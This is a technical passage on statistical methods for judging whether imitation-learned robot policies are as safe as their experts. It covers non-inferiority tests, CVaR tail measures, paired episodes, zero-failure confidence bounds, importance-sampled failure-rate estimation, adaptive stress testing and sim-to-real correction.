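The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that a learner is as safe as its expert, though researchers often conclude that it does. A test on few episodes will miss most differences between policies. If the expert fails in 1 of 50 episodes and the learner in 3, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.6, but the data are still compatible with the learner's failure rate being up to about 12 percentage points higher than the expert's.

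A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the learner:

1. Before testing, choose a margin m, the largest excess failure probability that would be acceptable.
2. Run both policies and calculate a confidence interval for the excess.
3. Call the learner non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below m.

The evaluator has to choose the margin m before seeing the interval, because otherwise they could pick one just above it. They also have to justify the margin. A margin of 2 percentage points allows the learner to fail three times as often as an expert that fails in 1% of episodes, even though it sounds strict.

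Recent statistical work on robot policies mostly tests for improvement. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) assumes that the new policy is no better than the old one and looks for evidence against that assumption. If the test finds none, the new policy may be equal, slightly worse or much worse.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, test the same assumption in a way that lets the evaluator stop early. After each pair of trials, they update a running score X:

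X(new) = X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result))

Each result lies between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. X starts at 1 and, if the new policy is no better, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare an improvement as soon as X reaches 20. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. If a result is 1 for an episode without a failure and 0 otherwise, adding m to each difference would turn this into a non-inferiority test.

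Snyder and colleagues also found that giving partial credit for progress distinguishes policies faster than scoring only success or failure. Partial credit is useful for comparing skill, but a safety test should not give a robot 90% of the credit for completing 90% of its task before hitting someone.

### The worst episodes

Two measures of tail risk, borrowed from finance, describe the bad end of the distribution, which averages can hide. *Value-at-risk* at level α is the smallest cost that at least a share α of episodes do not exceed. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of episodes. Suppose two policies have these costs in ten episodes, sorted from best to worst:

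- Expert: 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 10
- Learner: 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 30

| Measure | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6 |
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.8 | 7 (the eighth value) | 5 (the eighth value) |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | (8 + 10) / 2 = 9 | (6 + 30) / 2 = 18 |

The averages are equal, but the learner looks better on value-at-risk, which does not measure how bad the worst two episodes are. CVaR accounts for the episode with a cost of 30.

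Studies should state exactly how they calculate CVaR from a small sample. Some formulas average every cost at or above the value-at-risk, which here would include the eighth episode and lower the learner's result from 18 to 13.7.

### RAIL

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) used these measures to test whether imitation learners' bad episodes are worse than their experts'. They compared GAIL with their own method, RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning), which adds a penalty for high CVaR to GAIL's training objective. The penalty uses costs from the discriminator, because the learner never sees the true ones.

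The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the learners trained on 18 to 240 expert episodes per task. Four of the five MuJoCo tasks involve locomotion, and the fifth, Reacher, is a two-joint arm that moves its tip to a target. Santara and colleagues set α to 0.9, so CVaR covers the worst tenth of episodes. The cost of an episode is minus its return, so most costs are negative and lower is better.

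| Task | Value-at-risk: expert | GAIL | RAIL | CVaR: expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.88 | 9.55 | 7.28 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −3,746 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,150 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −5,404 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −9,252 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

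They also express each learner's tail risk relative to the expert's:

relative CVaR = 100% × (CVaR(expert) − CVaR(learner)) / |CVaR(expert)|

Negative values mean the learner's tail is worse than the expert's. Relative value-at-risk uses the same formula. The "gain in reliability" is RAIL's percentage minus GAIL's.

| Task | Relative value-at-risk: GAIL | RAIL | Relative CVaR: GAIL | RAIL | Gain in reliability (CVaR) |
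|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −62.4% | −23.8% | −109.0% | −48.4% | 60.6 points |
| Hopper | −53.2% | −0.2% | −49.6% | +39.4% | 89.0 points |
| HalfCheetah | −21.7% | −8.2% | −33.8% | −12.2% | 21.6 points |
| Walker | −1.6% | 0.0% | +45.4% | +70.5% | 25.1 points |
| Humanoid | −73.2% | −6.0% | −71.7% | +1.1% | 72.8 points |

GAIL's worst episodes were worse than the expert's in four of the five tasks, and RAIL's were better than GAIL's in all five. In Walker, the expert's worst episodes were worse than either learner's, even though it did very well in nine-tenths of its episodes. Both learners therefore look safe in this task partly because the expert was unreliable.

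The tail estimates rest on very few episodes. Santara and colleagues drew their histograms from 250 episodes, with 25 in the worst tenth, but calculated the tables from 50, with only 5 in the worst tenth. If a humanoid earns 9,800 when it stays up and 1,000 when it falls early, one more fall among those five episodes would raise the CVaR by 1,760. RAIL's advantage over the humanoid expert is only 49, which is too small to distinguish from chance. GAIL's large shortfalls are harder to dismiss, but the tables don't show the spread across training runs.

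The percentages also depend on where the reward scale starts. GAIL's CVaR in Hopper is 1,327 (49.6%) worse than the expert's. If the simulator added 1,000 to every episode's return, the gap would still be 1,327 but the percentage would drop to 36%. Normalised return doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the random policy's return cancels the added constant.

### Matching the expert's tail

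Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that RAIL lowers the learner's tail risk without taking account of the expert's. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL, aims for the lowest average cost, subject to

CVaR(learner) ≤ CVaR(expert)

They also prove that ordinary imitation can't guarantee a CVaR close to the expert's. A learner whose distribution of states and actions is within δ of the expert's can still have a CVaR that is worse by δ divided by the share of episodes in the tail. For example, a learner that matches its expert except in the worst tenth of episodes, where it does worse by 50, is worse by only 5 on average.

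In practice, Lacotte and colleagues trained the learner to minimize a weighted sum, average cost + λ × CVaR, which is weaker than the constraint. For Hopper and Walker they set λ to 0.05, so a drop of 50 in average cost can offset a rise of 1,000 in CVaR.

Each method was trained ten times, and 100 late versions of each learner were tested for 300 episodes. CVaR here covers the worst 30% of episodes, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

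| | Hopper: average cost | Hopper: CVaR | Walker: average cost | Walker: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −6,096 | −5,590 | −7,651 | −6,440 |
| GAIL | −5,428 ± 191 | −4,913 ± 231 | −6,542 ± 252 | −5,341 ± 352 |
| RAIL | −5,638 ± 220 | −5,141 ± 215 | −6,894 ± 241 | −6,012 ± 215 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | −5,622 ± 198 | −5,202 ± 222 | −6,921 ± 230 | −6,111 ± 202 |

None of the learners matched the expert's tail, and the difference between RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL is well within the uncertainty. When Lacotte and colleagues averaged only the ten best of the 100 versions, risk-sensitive GAIL did slightly better than the expert, with CVaRs of −5,595 and −6,451. But they picked those ten separately for each measure, which makes every method look better than it is.

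They also failed to reproduce the very poor tails that Santara and colleagues reported for GAIL, even though they used the same GAIL code. In Hopper, GAIL's CVaR was 12% worse than the expert's and its average was 11% worse, so its bad episodes were hardly worse than its overall performance would suggest. The two studies cover different shares of the tail, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, the claim that GAIL is especially prone to catastrophic episodes has weak support.

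### Does a high cost mean danger?

Santara and colleagues describe high-cost episodes as catastrophic failures, but their costs measure performance. In Reacher, a high cost mostly means that the arm stayed far from its target. In HalfCheetah, it can mean that the cheetah ran slowly. A high-cost episode in Hopper, Walker or Humanoid is stronger evidence of failure, since it may have ended early in a fall. But even a hopper that stands safely in place has a cost of −1,000, which is worse than the average for the worst tenth of GAIL's episodes.

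The 2018 results are an even weaker measure of physical danger. Lacotte and colleagues considered the MuJoCo tasks too predictable for a study of risk, so they added random noise to the costs in Hopper and Walker. An episode could then fall in the high-cost tail because of the noise, even if the robot moved normally.

CVaR is more informative about safety if the cost measures harm, such as impact speed or time spent in a hazardous area. *SafeMIL* moves toward this by reporting the CVaR of constraint cost separately from return. For a simple event such as a fall, an evaluator should count the falls directly, because the CVaR of a 0-or-1 cost adds little information. If 2% of episodes contain a fall, the CVaR of the worst tenth is 0.2, which is just ten times the failure probability.

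### Paired episodes

In the opening example, the expert failed in 10 of 1,000 episodes and the learner in 20. If both policies faced the same 1,000 starting conditions, the evaluator can also see which episodes each one failed:

| | Learner fails | Learner doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Expert doesn't fail | 14 | 976 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two policies had different outcomes in only 18 episodes. If their failure probabilities were equal, each policy would be equally likely to be the one that failed in each of those episodes. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then be 8,096 / 262,144, so the exact paired test (McNemar's test) gives a p-value of about 0.03. The usual unpaired test, which uses only the failure totals of 10 and 20, gives about 0.07, and an exact unpaired test gives about 0.10.

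Pairing also narrows the 95% confidence interval for the learner's excess failure rate, which is about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points with pairing and −0.1 to 2.1 without. With a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, the paired data show that the learner fails more often than the expert but is still non-inferior, because the margin allows for some extra failures.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general formula for n pairs:

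variance of paired difference = variance of unpaired difference − (2/n) × covariance of the two outcomes

In the example, the correlation between the two policies' failures is 0.42, and 1,000 pairs give about the same precision as 1,650 unpaired episodes per policy. Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulation with 22 shared seeds. Pairing narrowed the interval for one measure of inequality from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027], which excludes zero. Rare robot failures will probably correlate less strongly than economic averages do.

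To pair episodes properly, an evaluator has to control each source of randomness:

1. Write down a list of seeds and use each one once for the expert and once for the learner.
2. Use separate random-number generators for the starting position, for the environment and for the policy's own choices. If they share one, a learner that draws an extra random number at the first step will face different weather from then on.
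3. Tie each random event to a time step or an object, so that the gust at step 400 is the same whatever happened before it.

Pairing the learner's episodes with the expert's becomes less useful once their trajectories diverge. The same gust may hit the expert's hopper on the ground and the learner's in mid-air. A car that brakes at a fixed moment may be directly ahead of one policy's car and already behind the other's. Pairing therefore helps most with failures that depend on the starting conditions, and least with those that develop late in a long episode.

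If the failures were unrelated, the policies would almost never fail in the same episode. The split would be about 20 to 10, giving a p-value of about 0.10, the same as the exact unpaired test's. Pairing would then neither help nor hurt. Sharma warns that pairing hurts if the outcomes are negatively correlated, for instance if a tailwind makes the expert fall but steadies the learner.

### Absolute limits beside relative ones

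All these comparisons use a standard that may itself be unsafe, which is how Cao and Borrelli's racing imitator could beat its expert and still be unsafe. Theoretical guarantees have the same limitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen et al. (2021) prove that if an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, there is an upper bound on its likelihood when their imitator acts. They call the imitator "relatively 'safe'", since the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator runs a red light on one trip in 20, the theorem gives little protection against an imitator that does the same.

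Relative limits can also be too strict. If the expert fails once in 100,000 episodes and the learner once in 10,000, the risk ratio is 10, but the learner may be safe enough for a small, slow warehouse robot.

An absolute limit should be based on the consequences of failure. For example, if a laboratory can repair one robot a week and runs 500 episodes a week, it can tolerate a failure probability of 0.2%. Benchmarks often set limits without such a reason, and the choice can determine whether a policy passes. In MetaDrive, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* sets the cost limit at 5, while *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses 10, 20 and 40. A policy with an average cost of 8 would exceed the first limit but meet the other three.

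*DexDICE* (2026), which learns from one expert for safety and another for performance, compares methods across 38 tasks. It first checks whether each method's average cost is within an absolute limit, then ranks the methods that pass by their return.

An evaluator can use the same order with failure probabilities, first applying the absolute limit and then comparing the learner with the expert. The comparison is useful even if the learner meets the limit. In the warehouse example, if the expert fails a tenth as often as the learner, about nine in ten of the learner's failures are avoidable, at least for a controller with the expert's information.

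## Estimating rare failures from simulated episodes

A learner that completes 50 episodes without a failure could have a failure probability of up to 5.8% per episode, at 95% confidence. A robot that fails once in 10,000 episodes would almost always pass the same test, but one that fails once in 100 would pass about 60% of the time.

### What zero failures rule out

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

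(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the limit is 1 − 0.942 = 5.8%. If the true failure probability were any higher, more than 95% of 50-episode tests would contain at least one failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for early medical trials, where a few patients without side effects can make a treatment look harmless.

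When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ 3. The limit is then about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 50 episodes, the rule gives a limit of 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

| Failure probability to rule out | Episodes needed, no failures | Rule of three | Episodes needed, one failure |
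|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A test that allows no failures is hard to pass. To have a 90% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure, a learner needs a failure probability of at most about 0.0035%, which is 28 times lower than the 0.1% limit. An evaluator who expects a few failures should plan a longer test that allows some, and should fix its length in advance. Adding episodes after each failure until the learner passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

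Some of the perfect records described earlier are weaker evidence by this standard. SafeDAgger's learner drove at most nine laps in each traffic condition, so its perfect record is compatible with a crash on 28% of laps. Cao and Borrelli's filtered racing expert had no violations in 120 episodes, so its failure probability could be as high as 2.5%. The formula also assumes that each episode's starting state is drawn independently. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 1,000 episodes from one starting state are identical and count as a single test.

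### Intervals when some episodes fail

Suppose a learner fails in 3 of 1,000 episodes. The exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, has these ends:

- The lower end is the failure probability at which three or more failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests, which is 0.06%.
- The upper end is the failure probability at which three or fewer failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests, which is 0.87%.

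The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of −0.04% to 0.64% for the failure rate. The lower end is impossible because a rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. With no observed failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the learner never fails.

Measuring a rate precisely takes many more episodes than ruling out a high one. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number as

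n ≈ 1 / (p × ε²)

where ε is the standard error as a fraction of p. If p is 0.01%, a standard error of 10% takes a million episodes, about 100 of which will contain a failure.

### Random and guided testing

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that random testing can take a lot of computation, even in simulation. They trained agents by reinforcement learning to drive in TORCS and to keep a MuJoCo humanoid standing. They compared random testing with a guided method that focuses on starting conditions likely to cause failure.

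| | TORCS driving | MuJoCo humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | Any collision with a wall | Head below 0.7 metres |
| Starting condition | Shape of the track | Standing pose |
| Episodes to find one failure, random | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
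| Episodes to estimate the rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents, with the range in brackets. The last two rows give how many episodes it took for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate. Uesato and colleagues measured that rate separately, with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

The humanoid trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a failure in the median agent. An evaluator could therefore run as many episodes in testing as in training and still see no failures. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find one failure, while guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of preparation.

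Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This method is very easy to set up, and on the humanoid it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. For one of the five agents, however, none of those conditions still caused a failure, although the agent did fail from other starting conditions.

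Random testing was just as poor at choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the evaluator had no basis for ranking them. The guided method selected a policy that was more than three times as robust. Failure rates rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

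Uesato and colleagues checked these rankings by running 160,000 random episodes on each version. Two versions never failed, so they assigned each a failure probability of 1 in 160,000, which they describe as conservative. This is more cautious than assuming zero, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3 in 160,000, so the true rates could be higher than the ones they used.

### How guided estimation works

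The guided method starts with a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the chance of failure from a given starting condition. The final humanoid agent fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on failures of its earlier, weaker versions. These failures were already in the training record, so collecting them required no new episodes. The predictor also took as input how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

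To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 starting conditions for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails.

The share of these hand-picked episodes that end in failure would greatly overstate the failure probability. To estimate the true rate, the method uses *importance sampling*, which runs dangerous starting conditions more often than they normally occur and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

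1. Draw a starting condition x from the ordinary distribution and keep it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure. Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After n episodes, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of ordinary starting conditions.

The square root makes the estimate as precise as possible when f is accurate and the outcome from a given starting condition is partly random. Sampling in proportion to f itself would run too few episodes from conditions that are individually safe but very common.

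For example, suppose a humanoid has two kinds of starting pose, easy and awkward:

| | Easy | Awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary starting poses | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability f | 0.0001% | 1% |
| √f | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Share × √f | 0.00099 | 0.001 |
| Share of test episodes | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Weight of each failure | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The weight for each kind of pose is its share of ordinary episodes divided by its share of test episodes. Awkward poses make up 1% of ordinary episodes and lead to failure 1% of the time, while other poses lead to failure one time in a million. The true failure probability is therefore 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0101%. The evaluator would expect about one failure in 10,000 random episodes and about 50 in 10,000 guided episodes, nearly all from awkward poses. If exactly 50 awkward episodes fail, each with a weight of 0.0199, the estimate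 is 50 × 0.0199 / 10,000, or about 0.01%. Its standard error is about 0.002 percentage points, and random testing would need about 256,000 episodes to match that.

### When weak and strong agents fail differently

The predictor has to identify which starting conditions are riskier, which requires the weaker agents to fail in roughly the same situations as the final one. An error that scales every risk equally, such as overstating each by a factor of ten, cancels out, and the method chooses the same mix of starting conditions.

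Suppose another 1% of starting poses have the feet crossed. The weaker agents never fell from these poses, so the predictor gives them a failure probability of 0.000001%. The final agent falls from 1 in 100 of them, which doubles its true failure probability to about 0.02%. A guided test of 10,000 episodes will include only about five crossed-feet poses, so about 95% of such tests will contain no fall from one. Those tests will give estimates of around 0.01%, half the true rate. In most of the other tests, a single crossed-feet fall has a weight of about 20 and raises the estimate to about 0.21%, ten times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

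Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method can underestimate the failure rate in this way. They argue that predictors trained on weak agents usually overestimate risk, and their humanoid predictor also gives higher risks for poses unlike any in its data. The latter wouldn't help with the crossed-feet poses, which the weaker agents had met many times. They also suggest running random testing alongside the guided method and trusting the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps little when failures are too rare for random testing to find. The best evidence that their predictors covered the main failures is that their estimates agreed with those from millions of random episodes, but this evidence covers only two tasks.

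Earlier versions of an imitation learner could serve as the weaker agents. With behaviour cloning, an evaluator would have to save early checkpoints and run them to collect failures. DAgger's training record may already contain some failures, but these often come from the expert and learner acting together, which may fail in different places from the learner alone.

When the evaluator compares the learner with the expert, starting conditions chosen for the learner's failures may rarely include those in which the expert fails. The test would then usually overstate the learner's excess failure probability. The evaluator could train a second predictor for the expert and use each predictor to draw half the starting conditions. Running both policies from every starting condition preserves the benefits of pairing.

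### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way in which a system can fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t being a failure

where s is the simulator's state and a is a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's sudden movement. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances and earns more reward for causing a failure with likely ones. Researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors at a pedestrian crossing. It is still in use, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

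The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure probability. If one sequence of events leads to a crash with probability 1 in a million, and 1,000 others each do so with probability 1 in 2 million, the total is about 500 times the probability of the most likely sequence. Stress testing is useful for finding and fixing faults, but it can't provide a failure rate.

Adaptive stress testing also has trouble finding varied and useful failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided, and to repeat the same type of crash. They reduced both problems by adding knowledge about driving to the reward. The search also takes a lot of computation in detailed simulators. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding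 Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used failures from a less detailed simulator to guide the search in a detailed one, so the search there needed far fewer steps.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a differential version of the search, which looks for events that make one system fail but not another. This version suits comparisons with an expert particularly well because, with the learner and its expert as the two systems, it would look for failures that the expert avoids under the same disturbances.

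### Estimating rates from disturbances

Disturbances during an episode can also be used to estimate a failure rate. O'Kelly and colleagues did this for a car on a simulated motorway, using the *cross-entropy method*. The method runs a batch of episodes, selects the most dangerous ones and shifts the traffic distribution towards them. After several rounds, it estimates the rate with importance weights. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

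The method needs a graded measure of danger to rank episodes that don't end in a crash. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time to collision during the episode. Uesato and colleagues argue that the method would have worked badly in their tests, where each episode counted only as a failure or a success.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the disturbance depend on the current state. A network chooses the distribution q of disturbances x at every step, and the weight of an episode is a product over its steps:

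weight = [d(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] × [d(x₂ | s₂) / q(x₂ | s₂)] × …

where d is the ordinary distribution of disturbances. They compared this with random testing and a version of the cross-entropy method that ignores the state. Each estimate used 50,000 episodes, and they repeated it ten times. The error is the average difference from a reference rate based on 10 million random episodes.

| Task | Failure probability | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
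|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.0020% | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 0.0059% | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 0.0022% | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.0066% | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method pushed it in only one direction, so it missed about half of the failure probability every time. Its ten estimates agreed closely, so an evaluator without the 10 million reference episodes would have had good reason to trust them. Random testing was much less precise, but the wide spread of its estimates made the uncertainty obvious.

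### Guided estimates in recent robot studies

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to estimate failure rates for a four-legged Go2 robot in MuJoCo, with bumps and hollows in the ground as the disturbances. The original policy failed in an estimated 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes, and an improved system that switched to a specialist policy in risky states failed in an estimated 1.47. Each estimate used about 120,000 episodes. For the original policy, importance sampling produced at least 681 failures, compared with about 43 expected from random sampling. Failures include getting stuck and running out of time, so these are not fall rates.

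The same risk predictor determined the training terrain, the test terrain and when the specialist was used. This saves effort, but a danger that the predictor misses will be rare in both the training data and the test. A separate test predictor, trained on different data, would be more likely to reveal such a danger.

He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate dropped from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). They describe these estimates as imprecise because the *effective sample size* is only 12.44, where

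effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This number can understate the precision of an estimate for rare failures. In the two-pose example it is about 5,100 for 10,000 guided episodes, although the estimate is as precise as one from 256,000 random episodes. The intervals can't account for a kind of failure that none of the 50 recorded trials contained, because He and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling those trials.

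*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) replaces resampling with a bound that holds for any finite number of weighted episodes. Such a bound has to allow for the largest possible weight, so in the crossed-feet example, where one failure could have a weight of 20, it would be much wider than the resampled interval.

### What a simulated rate leaves out

Even a precise estimate applies only to one trained network, in one simulator, with one distribution of starting conditions and disturbances. Suppose a robot falls in 5% of episodes with a hard push and never falls otherwise. If the simulator includes a hard push in 1% of episodes, the simulated failure rate is 0.05%. If hard pushes occur in 4% of real episodes, the real rate would be 0.2%, and running more simulated episodes would not correct the error. An evaluator who has recorded the pushes can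 recalculate the weights for the new frequency without running the simulator again.

For driving, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) requires simulated traffic to match real data in both ordinary behaviour and the frequency of critical events. Its method adjusts how often simulated human drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics. But the calibration uses crashes between human drivers, who may react differently to an automated car.

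The simulator's physics and images can be wrong too, and even a small error can matter, as the 20-millisecond delay did in Jammot and Özdil's humanoid tests. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports a robot policy that was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another. At least one of those results must be a poor prediction of how the physical robot would perform, and the simulated failure counts don't show which.

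### Combining simulated and real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. One version of their estimate is

real rate ≈ simulated rate in the extra scenes + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenes

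Suppose the robot fails in 2% of 10,000 extra simulated scenes. In 60 paired scenes, it fails 6 times in reality and twice in simulation. Adding the difference, 4/60 or 6.7 percentage points, to the 2% gives an estimate of 8.7%. The real trials alone would give 10%. The estimate is lower because the robot failed more often in simulation in the paired scenes (3.3%) than in the extra ones (2%), which suggests that the paired scenes were slightly harder than average.

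Badithela and colleagues tested the approach on a robot arm that picked up objects, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. Each estimate used 60 paired trials. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, by just over 20% at 0.59, and not at all at −0.05. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, developed a related method whose intervals remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops testing.

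These savings apply to average scores and would not make rare real failures easy to measure. If a robot fails in 5% of real scenes where the simulator predicts success, 60 paired trials have about a 5% chance of including no such failure, no matter how many simulated episodes are added. An evaluator who assumes nothing about where a physical robot fails still needs about 3,000 real episodes without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that it fails in at most 0.1% of episodes.

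## Comparing methods across tasks, training runs and settings

A researcher can train one network with method A and another with method B, test each for 5,000 episodes and still not know which method is safer. If A's network fails in 6% of episodes and B's in 10%, the difference is far too large to come from chance variation between episodes, so A's network is the better choice of the two. But another network trained with method B might fail in only 4% of episodes, which would reverse the ranking.

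A claim that method A is safer than method B can cover much more than new episodes, and each extension needs its own evidence.

| The claim should hold for | What the researcher has to vary |
|---|---|
| New episodes with the same two networks | Starting conditions and disturbances |
| New networks trained by the same methods | Random seed of the training run |
| Other tasks | Robots, roads and simulators |
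| Other experts | The policy that supplies the labels |
| Other settings | Thresholds, network sizes and amounts of data |

More test episodes strengthen the evidence only for the claim in the first row. That claim is enough for a developer who will ship one particular network, but a paper that recommends a method usually implies most of the other claims too.

### Training runs and test episodes

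If a researcher trains a method k times and tests each network for n episodes, the average failure rate has a standard error of approximately

standard error = √( s² / k + p(1 − p) / (k × n) )

where p is the method's average failure probability and s is the standard deviation of the networks' true failure probabilities. Suppose p is 10% and s is 4 percentage points.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
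|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.8 points |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 1.3 points |

With a single training run, the standard error cannot fall below 4 points, however many episodes are tested. Testing ten training runs on 50 episodes each reduces it to 1.8 points, using a tenth as many episodes as the third row.

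Training usually costs much more than testing, so it makes sense to test each network for longer than 50 episodes. If one training run costs as much as C test episodes, the most efficient number of episodes per run is

n = √( C × p(1 − p) / s² )

For C = 10,000, this gives 750 episodes. Beyond that, the researcher would learn more by saving the compute for another training run.

Comparing two methods takes more runs than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. If p and s are close to the values above and each run has 500 episodes, a researcher would need about 13 training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

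Occasional bad runs are even harder to rule out. If five training runs all turn out well, up to 45% of runs could still produce a dangerous network, according to the same formula used for zero failures in test episodes. With ten good runs, the figure is up to 26%.

### How much training runs differ

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test between them gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows how far apart the averages can be but not how often this happens. It is still a good reason to distrust small samples, and *How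 Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues suggest checking whether a study has enough runs by simulating a 25% improvement. The researcher copies the results, multiplies the copy by 1.25, resamples both sets many times and counts how often a significance test detects the difference. If it rarely does, the study needs more runs. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper but not for the less stable combinations of algorithm and task. In a safety study, the researcher could halve the failure rates instead of raising the returns.

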